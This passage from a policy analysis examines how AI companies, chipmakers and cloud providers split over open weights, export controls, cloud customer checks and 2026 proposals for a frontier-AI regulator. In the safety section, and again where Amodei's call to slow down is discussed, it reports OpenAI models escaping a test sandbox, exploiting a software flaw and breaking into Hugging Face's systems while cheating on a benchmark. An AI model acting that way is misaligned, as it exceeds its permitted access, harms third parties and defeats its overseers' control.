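A comparison of the two lists supports the same conclusion. Of the 21 companies the Commission lists as full signatories of the code, 11 also signed the July letter, including Mistral, IBM and Black Forest Labs, a German image-model developer that publishes weights. Most of the other ten are small European companies, and Anthropic is the only frontier lab among them.

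| Developer | Its most capable models | Open-weight letter | Open Secure AI Alliance | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Did not sign | Not listed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Closed; has published smaller ones | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Google | Closed; publishes smaller ones | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Meta | Closed; publishes weaker ones | Signed | Not listed | Refused |
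| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Planned in July 2026 to publish Grok's weights | Signed, as SpaceX | Partner | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Open | Signed | Partner | Signed |
| Nvidia | Open | Led it | Led it | Not listed |

Whether a company signed the code is an imperfect measure of what it wants. The Act binds companies anyway, so a refusal may mean only that a company prefers to show its compliance in its own way. Companies also made these decisions in 2025, when the models they published were much weaker than Large 4 or Kimi K3.

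### Arguments about safety

Amodei's central safety argument is that a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. The companies behind the July letter accept this. They wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models have their own dangers. Thieves can steal them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and relying on a few providers means one failure affects many users. When the weights are public, independent researchers can study a model and find its weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source software.

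Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that openness makes safeguards harder to develop. The comparison with software has a weak point. Users of an open-source program install fixes to protect themselves, but someone who wants to build a weapon with the help of a published model will keep the old version even if the developer releases a safer one.

Both sides could draw arguments from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. Nvidia cited the case as proof that defenders need powerful open models.

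Futurum's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* replies that attackers can use the same open models, without safeguards to stop them. Few security teams have the hardware and skill to do what Hugging Face did. A closed lab could also have solved this particular problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of its model. But the incident is awkward for closed labs too, because OpenAI kept the weights private and still lost control of what its models did.

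Open models are also easier to justify when the risk is cyberattacks, because defenders can often repair software within days. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. The July letter and the alliance's announcement discuss defense against cyberattacks, but neither answers this concern.

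Both sides say they want evidence, but they disagree about when it should come. Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a particular open model is too risky. The letter's signatories also favor rigorous evaluation, but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Governments that wait for a published model to cause real harm will have no way to withdraw it, but acting on tests alone may lead them to block useful models because of dangers that never appear.

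Better technology could narrow this disagreement. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. If developers could reliably keep dangerous abilities out of a model's weights, it would matter much less that they can't recall the weights after release. But nobody has yet shown that such methods can stop skilled, determined people from restoring those abilities.

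### Arguments about competition

Supporters say open weights make AI cheaper and keep customers from depending on one supplier. A hospital or a small software company can adapt an open model to its needs and change cloud providers without losing its work. Huang said in early 2026 that a quarter of all AI-generated text came from open models.

Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Critics still accuse Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. That motive is plausible because, as Axios notes, cheap open models could turn AI into something like a commodity and cut profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public.

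Amodei answers that Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese models, and that shielding American AI companies from competition, as a ban would, has never been the goal. This public opposition is some evidence of sincerity, because a ban would probably have brought Anthropic customers. But the measures Amodei does support would also burden competitors. Limits on distillation would slow companies that train models on Claude's outputs, and mandatory tests would be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones.

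Supporters of open-weight models have interests too. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell processors. Tom's Hardware points out that, unlike Google and Amazon, companies running open models on their own machines or in regional clouds have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's.

The signatories also warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", but this argument depends on the rules being national, so that American developers face foreign competitors who aren't bound by them. An international agreement that China joined would remove most of that problem. It would not reduce dependence on a few suppliers, and could increase it by taking open models off the market everywhere. A company that cares mainly about foreign rivals could therefore accept a treaty limiting open weights, while one that sells independence from closed labs could not. It is unclear from the letter which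 signatories belong to each group.

### How deep the split goes

The disagreement is narrow and concerns control over models after release. Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia wants a blanket ban, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) emphasized. Companies with open models and companies with closed ones have both accepted the EU's rules on documentation and risk. Control after release leaves little room for compromise because a developer can't partly recall a model the way it can negotiate over how many tests to run.

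Mandatory testing falls in between. Amodei presents it as neutral between open and closed models, and many open-weight developers might accept it in principle, but their support would depend on how testers treat safeguards. An open model may pass when tested as published but fail if testers first try to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would. A closed competitor with the same abilities could still pass because of the filters and monitoring around it. Two companies could therefore both endorse "safety testing" but disagree over whether testers should try to remove safeguards first.

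Some of the people most worried about AI work at closed-model labs, and others work at open-weight developers. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Axios lists employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the supporters and says that Anthropic joined them. These employees don't speak for their companies, but their petition suggests that views on slowing AI down do not follow views on open weights.

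Companies also differ in how much their business depends on one side. Mistral has built its business around models that customers can run themselves. Meta can make money with either open or closed models and has moved between them, so its support for open weights could end the next time its strategy changes. OpenAI and Google could stop publishing small open-weight models without losing much. If a split means a lasting difference in interests, this one involves fewer companies than the 270 signatures suggest.

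The effect of a limit on publishing model weights depends on its threshold. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would barely affect OpenAI, Google or Meta, which already keep theirs closed. It would mainly affect Mistral and Chinese developers, and only if their models counted as capable enough. A limit set at a fixed level of capability would cover more models over time. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, so a threshold that covers only closed models when governments sign a treaty could cover the best open ones before the treaty is ratified.

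## Chipmakers and cloud providers

Governments would probably check compliance with a treaty on AI training by monitoring chips and data centers, which are much harder to hide than a model's weights. A frontier model's weights can fit on a few hard drives that inspectors could easily miss. The machines that train the model fill buildings that can use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies know how to make their processors.

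Governments would need help from chipmakers, data center owners and cloud providers to check compliance with a treaty limiting AI training. A chipmaker knows how many processors it has sold and to whom, and the owner of a data center knows where those processors are now. A cloud provider knows who is renting them, and can often recognize a large training run from the number of processors one customer uses for weeks. A law could force companies to hand over these records, but their engineers would still have to make the checks work. All of these companies earn more when the world buys more computing power, so they have a reason to resist such a treaty.

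### What Nvidia could lose

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, meaning it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. A treaty that reduced its sales by $10 billion would therefore reduce its pre-tax profit by roughly $7.5 billion, unless it also cut research and staff.

Nvidia has also promised to pay its suppliers $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, which is more than 13 times what it spent on making its products that quarter. If sales stayed at their current record level, the company would need over three years to use up that much supply. It could probably delay or cancel some orders, but even a treaty that only slowed the growth of computing power might leave it paying for parts it couldn't sell.

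Export controls have been much less costly so far because demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) quotes Huang telling investors in August 2026 that the company had enough supply for about 70 percent of demand. When Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it can sell it to a waiting buyer elsewhere. Its annual sales by location of customers' headquarters, listed in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, show how little it has needed China.

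| Customers' headquarters | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $77.5 billion (59%) | $149.6 billion (69%) |
| Taiwan | $23.6 billion (18%) | $42.3 billion (20%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $25.0 billion (19%) | $19.7 billion (9%) |
| Other countries | $4.4 billion (3%) | $4.3 billion (2%) |

Sales to Chinese companies fell by about a fifth, while total revenue rose by 65 percent. The table is only a rough guide to where the chips end up, because many Taiwanese customers build servers for companies elsewhere.

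Nvidia's main argument against export controls is that Chinese companies that can't buy its chips buy Huawei's instead and write their software for them, which makes those customers harder to win back later. Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

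Nvidia also wants more buyers because it depends on so few. In October 2025, four direct customers accounted for 65 percent of the money it was owed (Game Industry Library, 2025). Some of these may be server makers rather than final users, but Nvidia's largest final customers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all design their own chips. Smaller cloud providers and foreign governments are less likely to become competitors. Nvidia therefore has a reason to oppose any rule that reduces the number of companies or countries able to buy processors, even if total sales stay the same.

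A treaty could conceivably help Nvidia regain a large market if China accepted inspections and the United States lifted its export controls. But most of Nvidia's revenue comes from American companies racing to build bigger data centers, and it would lose far more if a treaty ended that race. Nvidia therefore has an interest in good relations between the two governments, but also in avoiding limits on computing power.

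### Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it no longer needed. The administration relented that summer, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips. Game Industry Library reports that Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales by that fall.

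President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful processor. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the new policy, officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they would deny it. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

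In July 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. On November 17, the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping the chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

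Kress had been in the job for five days. Huang resigned on November 12 amid questions about his relationship with the head of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). By December 1, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) was calling Huang the chief executive again and said his resignation had lasted 11 days.

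Nvidia's change of policy as soon as Huang left is weak evidence that the company had been following his beliefs rather than its own interests. The scandal and a new export rule arrived in the same week, and both made Chinese sales riskier for whoever was in charge. Nvidia had also begun to tighten its policy while Huang was still there. On November 7, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

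The smuggling is relevant to whether a treaty could rely on chipmakers' statements. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's AI chips. American prosecutors have since brought several smuggling cases. According to estimates from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), restricted Nvidia processors needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China. Nvidia may not have known where its products went after the first sale, and an inspector who had only its sales records wouldn't know either.

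### Chips that report their location

A server in a known place can track processors after a sale by exchanging coded messages with them and timing their replies. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area. Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so a smuggler can't use them to make a processor in China appear to be in Texas. A smuggler could try to steal the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, or keep the chip offline.

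The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check on advanced chips that American companies export. In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief responded to such proposals with a post rejecting kill switches and back doors in processors. Nvidia argued that any hidden control would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained such features.

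That winter, Nvidia said it had built software that lets data center owners see where their processors are, and that customers could choose whether to install it. The company therefore objects mostly to mandatory tracking and to features that let someone else shut a chip down. It can no longer plausibly claim that locating chips is technically impossible. DuPont similarly conceded in 1986 that CFC substitutes were possible, but it hoped to sell them, whereas Nvidia has little to gain from a location requirement.

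Nvidia fears that if its chips have to report their location to the US government, foreign buyers will choose a competitor whose chips don't. This problem would largely disappear if a treaty put the same requirement on Huawei. Location checks might then be one of the few rules that Nvidia opposed in the United States but could accept in an international agreement. Nvidia would still have to persuade Chinese customers that the United States couldn't use the system for anything besides checking location.

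### AMD, TSMC and ASML

AMD is Nvidia's closest American competitor in AI processors, but the two have wanted much the same export policy. Like Nvidia, AMD designed a weaker chip for China, lost sales when Washington restricted it, and accepted the 15 percent deal. American controls apply to processors above a certain level of performance, whoever designs them, so AMD gains no advantage over Nvidia from stricter limits. It could gain from a rule aimed only at the largest supplier, but nobody has seriously proposed one for a treaty.

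TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, as well as the chips Google and Amazon design. A rule that shifted sales from one of these companies to another would hardly affect TSMC, but a limit on the total number of AI processors would hurt it badly, since chips for AI and other high-performance computing bring in more than half its revenue. TSMC also has to help enforce export controls by checking that customers ordering chips aren't acting for banned companies. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways a manufacturer can show that a chip is exempt.

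ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never allowed it to sell those machines to China, but ASML sold so many older models there that China provided about 36 percent of its revenue in 2024. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, complained that year that economic motives were increasingly driving the restrictions. Chip manufacturers order these machines well before they need them, so a treaty that lowered their expectations of demand could reduce ASML's orders before any limit took effect.

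The chip industry looks fairly united against limits on computing power. It also depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. This concentration makes the supply chain easy to monitor, but it also gives each company more influence over its government than an ordinary manufacturer would have.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its "AI diffusion" rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 close allies could buy as many American AI chips as they liked. Most countries faced a cap, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. The largest cloud providers could get permission to build data centers in capped countries without applying for a license each time, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

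Companies criticized the rule for different reasons. The table's entries for the four companies that sent proposals to the Trump administration in March 2025 come from *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). Nvidia and Oracle had made their views public in January.

| Company | What it wanted | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter caps on middle-tier countries, and a ban on H20 sales to China | Sells models and makes no money from exporting chips |
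| OpenAI | More countries in the top tier, and a ban on Huawei chips | Wants to sell its models and build data centers abroad |
| Microsoft | More countries in the top tier, and stricter enforcement of the security standards for data centers | Has large clouds abroad that can meet the standards |
| Google | Wholesale changes, because the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American clouds | Has large clouds abroad |
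| Oracle | No rule | Was investing heavily in Malaysia, a middle-tier country, and had TikTok as a customer |
| Nvidia | No rule | Sells chips to all of these countries |

Most of these positions match the companies' sources of income. Microsoft, for example, said that small data center operators in Asia and the Middle East were renting out processors without asking who was using them, and it wanted the government to stop them. Those operators were also its competitors, and Microsoft would find it much easier than they would to prove that its buildings were secure.

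More important for a treaty, Google's submission asked the administration to promote an international norm under which only a company's home government could examine its models in depth. Foreign or international inspectors could then see very little of Google's work. Under an agreement, each government could still inspect its own companies, but the other parties would have to trust the results.

Despite these disagreements, BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It then withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Anthropic was the only one of the six that wanted tighter caps, and officials who favored strict controls had few other allies in the industry.

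### The GAIN AI Act

A clearer fight between Nvidia and its customers began later in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced processors to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate added the act to its version of the annual defense bill in October.

Microsoft and Anthropic publicly supported the act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it also supported the act, while Google and Meta had not taken a position. The act would have given American cloud providers priority for scarce chips and left Chinese clouds such as Alibaba's with fewer. Nvidia replied that it already served American customers first, and Huang called the act even worse for the country than the diffusion rule. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also opposed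 it.

Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December 2025, and Trump announced the H200 sales within days. Two of the largest companies in the world had opposed Nvidia, their main chip supplier, and lost. The White House backed Nvidia, much as it had backed American oil and coal companies in the fight over Kyoto. A cloud provider waiting for scarce processors also might not want to quarrel openly with the company that allocates them, which could explain why Amazon supported the act privately.

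The cloud providers did get part of what they wanted. When BIS allowed H200 sales the next month, it required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply.

Support for the GAIN AI Act does not imply support for a treaty. Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain from the act because it favored American buyers over Chinese ones. A treaty that China would sign would have to treat the two sides more equally, which would remove that benefit. Nvidia's opposition to the act is also an uncertain guide to its position on a treaty, since a treaty might open the Chinese market that export controls closed. The export-control fights are better evidence of how these companies behave when a rule threatens their income. They suggest that Nvidia will fight such a rule hard and that its customers will sometimes take the opposite side.

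### The cost of checking cloud customers

Governments that wanted to limit training runs would have to know who was renting large amounts of computing power and what for. American officials have tried to collect this information. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold that few if any models had reached at the time. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finished the cloud rule.

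Rules like these have a fixed cost, because a provider needs lawyers, software and trained staff however many customers it has. Suppose, hypothetically, that compliance costs $20 million a year. A provider with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. With a gap this wide, Kennard's model predicts that the large provider would favor the rule.

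The burden of checking customers depends on more than a provider's size. A specialist that rents whole buildings to a dozen AI labs can check its customers cheaply, even if it is much smaller than Amazon. Medium-sized providers that rent machines by the hour to anyone with a credit card have the most to lose. The largest clouds could also lose foreign customers if the rule is only national. A German carmaker, for example, might not want a supplier that reports its work to Washington, and could move to a European or Chinese cloud that doesn't. A treaty would put the same reporting duty on those clouds.

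Microsoft has gone furthest in supporting such duties. In a May 2023 policy paper, it proposed that governments license the data centers that run the most capable models and require their operators to know their customers, as banks must. Google has put more emphasis on the burden that rules place on American cloud providers. Amazon has said less in public, and its private support for the GAIN AI Act concerned chip supply, not customer monitoring. Oracle called the diffusion rule one of the most destructive ever to hit American technology. It had more to fear from the rule than Microsoft did because it was trying to catch up with larger cloud providers by expanding quickly abroad.

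Customer checks became a reality on November 19, 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia processors in other countries. Such rentals had generally been legal, even though the companies couldn't buy the same chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that found large data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

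Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than the many thousands of chips that leading labs use to train their models.

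BIS also counts data centers together if a network lets them share work as a single system. This is meant to keep a Chinese company from avoiding the threshold by renting 500 processors in each of ten buildings and connecting them. A cloud provider can still serve Chinese customers below the limit, but it must find out who ultimately owns them and track how much they use across all its linked sites. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the requirement for "robust due diligence", which extends to indirect ownership.

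These are many of the checks a treaty on training would need, although their purpose here is to keep Chinese companies out. The details of the rule also favor large American firms. It requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many sales to companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud provider has to wait for a license to buy processors that Microsoft can install in the same city after completing some paperwork.

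Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or canceled in the rule's first two weeks or so. Some of that business may return when the licensing rules become clearer, so the figure is an upper estimate of permanent losses. Still, it is large enough that clouds with many Chinese customers will want the rule changed, while those with few will not mind it. Public comments to BIS, due by January 19, should show which providers fall into each group.

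### When one company owns part of another

The companies in this part of the industry own large shares of each other. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court filings in early 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic. Nvidia's investments in other companies had reached $109.7 billion by October 25, 2026, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3*. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025.

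Such ties could soften a split, because an investor shares in the gains of a company that a rule helps, but a minority stake doesn't give the investor much of those gains. Suppose a treaty would raise a lab's profit by $1 billion and reduce a cloud provider's by $500 million. A cloud provider that owned 14 percent of the lab would gain $140 million from its stake and still be $360 million worse off. It would have to own half the lab to break even.

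Anthropic has kept calling for chip controls despite its financial ties to Google and Nvidia. In March 2025, Google criticized the diffusion rule for going too far, while Anthropic, which it partly owned, wanted tighter caps. Google's shares carried no voting rights, so it couldn't have ordered Anthropic to change its position. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In July 2026, Anthropic was still calling for chip controls, and it did not sign Nvidia's letter on open weights.

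Cross-ownership does little to settle arguments over which companies a rule should favor, but it gives companies in every layer another reason to oppose a slowdown. If a treaty slowed AI development so much that both a cloud provider and a lab it partly owns lost money, the stake would add to the provider's losses. Nvidia's investments are worth almost as much as three months of its revenue, and most of them would probably fall in value if investors expected less spending on AI.

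Long-term contracts probably tie these companies together more tightly than shares do. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal put the value of OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centers. If a treaty stopped OpenAI from training larger models, OpenAI might not need all that capacity or be able to pay for it. A limit on frontier models could therefore hurt Oracle even if the treaty didn't mention cloud computing. If OpenAI supported such a treaty, it would risk being left with contracts it couldn't use.

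### Companies that do everything

Google already makes models, designs chips and runs data centers, so it doesn't need to buy into other layers of the industry. Any conflict between these businesses is internal. Two of its positions reflect different parts of the company. In 2025 its public objection to the diffusion rule concerned its cloud business. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, proposed an industry body to test frontier models, an idea Huang lobbied against.

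A split inside a company helps governments less than a split between companies, because officials have no competing accounts to compare. Google's executives, for example, argue in private and then send the government one answer. If its cloud business wins an argument over a proposed rule, officials may never learn that its AI lab would have accepted the rule.

An integrated company can also make a treaty easier by giving governments advice about chips that doesn't depend on Nvidia's opinion. Google trains its Gemini models largely on its own chips, so it can tell a government whether location checks or limits on training are practical. Amazon and Microsoft have less experience with their own processors but could do the same. Some of these companies would like Nvidia to have less influence.

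AI labs are moving in the same direction. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would design its own processors with Broadcom. The same month, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it installs more AMD chips and AMD's stock price rises. Like AMD, OpenAI therefore benefits financially if chip sales grow.

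Companies that train models can also rent out computing power. According to Duprey, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in the summer of 2026 that Meta was getting many offers for its chips at well above what it had paid. That premium reflects a shortage, which a treaty restricting new chips would make worse. Companies that already owned large data centers could then charge more for them, while Nvidia, TSMC and ASML lost sales. A freeze on new chips might therefore divide data center owners from their suppliers more sharply than any export control has. For that to happen, the owners would have to believe that the freeze would last and that governments wouldn't later restrict how they used their existing machines.

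## What the 2026 split did to policy in Washington

In the second half of 2026, American AI companies openly disagreed about whether the government should regulate frontier models. The United States has more frontier labs than any other country, so the dispute is a good test of business-conflict theory. If the theory is right, the split should have made it easier for officials to write rules. Falkner's warning also applies, because a few objecting firms with access to the right official might still have blocked the rules.

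### Three proposals for a regulator

Over about five weeks that summer, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted outsiders to test these models before release, the United States to set the terms, and the rules to cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Each plan borrowed from an existing institution.

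- **Aviation.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency could block a model's release from its first day.
- **Finance.** Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and a federal agency oversees. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but the government could later make a review compulsory for any model on the American market.
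- **Nuclear inspection.** Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The United States would lead it, and it would certify both countries and companies. Those that failed could lose access to frontier models and markets.

The plans differ most in who would have the final say. Amodei would give it to a government official. Hassabis would start with a body that depends on the industry for money and expertise. Altman's plan relies on other countries wanting American models badly enough to accept the conditions, much as the Montreal Protocol relied on countries wanting to keep trading with its members.

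The labs also had a commercial reason to want a regular procedure. During the same weeks, the government twice improvised restrictions on frontier models, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that could lose sales to a sudden order might well prefer a regulator with published standards. Like DuPont in 1986, the labs could no longer expect to operate without restrictions if no new rule was adopted.

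Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, publicly praised Hassabis's plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it excellent.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

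Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose a halt. His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
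3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so Amodei said some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman thought the labs could start without it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a great idea, promised that OpenAI would follow, and said it did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

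The table draws on Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, which collected the other leaders' responses.

| Leader | Slowing down together | Rules and outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | For it, though progress would still be rapid | Wants mandatory national safety requirements |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | Wants an industry-funded standards body |
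| Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Wants competitors to test each other's models |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Likes embedded evaluators, but opposes control by "a handful of entities" |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Against it; each lab should set its own pace | Says companies already face "significant liability" for harm |
| Huang, Nvidia | Against it; each company should set its own pace | "we don't need any new laws" |

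Most of these positions fit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells more processors when labs race each other. Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders and planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and equipment, according to Duprey. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could have left Meta behind, with expensive equipment it couldn't fully use. Microsoft relies partly on other companies' frontier models, so Nadella had reason to worry about letting a few labs write the rules.

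Musk's position is harder to explain. SpaceX was also behind the leading labs, and it tentatively planned to have 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2027. A slowdown threatened that investment as much as it threatened Meta's, but Musk backed one and pointed out that he had long warned about AI. Belief explains at least his public statements better than commercial interest does.

The camps also changed between July and September. OpenAI and Google had signed Nvidia's letter defending open weights, which Anthropic had refused to sign, but two months later they were on Anthropic's side against Nvidia. A government that wants corporate allies therefore has to look for them again with each proposed rule.

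### The lobbying against the standards body

Mark Zuckerberg had started lobbying before Amodei's essay appeared. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with President Trump in the week of August 17. By September 4, the White House was no longer considering the kind of federal agency that Amodei wanted. It was considering only two options, a body modeled on FINRA, as Hassabis had proposed, and a voluntary rating system like the one American film studios run through their trade association.

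Hassabis's version soon faltered as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-September that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang had separately urged Trump not to create the body, arguing that it would give too much power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report, adds that they questioned how the body would choose its members and operate, and that the plan then stalled.

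Administration officials disagreed too. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted stronger oversight, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wanted as little as possible. Senior officials had met almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Each side could cite large AI companies that agreed with it.

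The three executives alone may not have changed Trump's mind. He thought that slowing AI could help China and that the government's existing powers were enough, and Sacks had been telling him much the same. But they called while the administration was still considering a standards body, and the idea made no progress afterwards. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September 25, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

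Musk publicly praised Hassabis's plan that summer, then reportedly lobbied against it in private. Vormedal and Meckling treat this kind of inconsistency as a sign of strategic support. Musk may also have sincerely wanted a slowdown but objected to his competitors supervising it. He is suing OpenAI, and SpaceX competes with all three labs that he thought would dominate the supervising body.

### The White House Accord

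Zuckerberg then helped write the alternative. At a White House state dinner in late September, he discussed AI with House Speaker Mike Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg next talked to Huang about principles the industry could accept and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped gather support, and some people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

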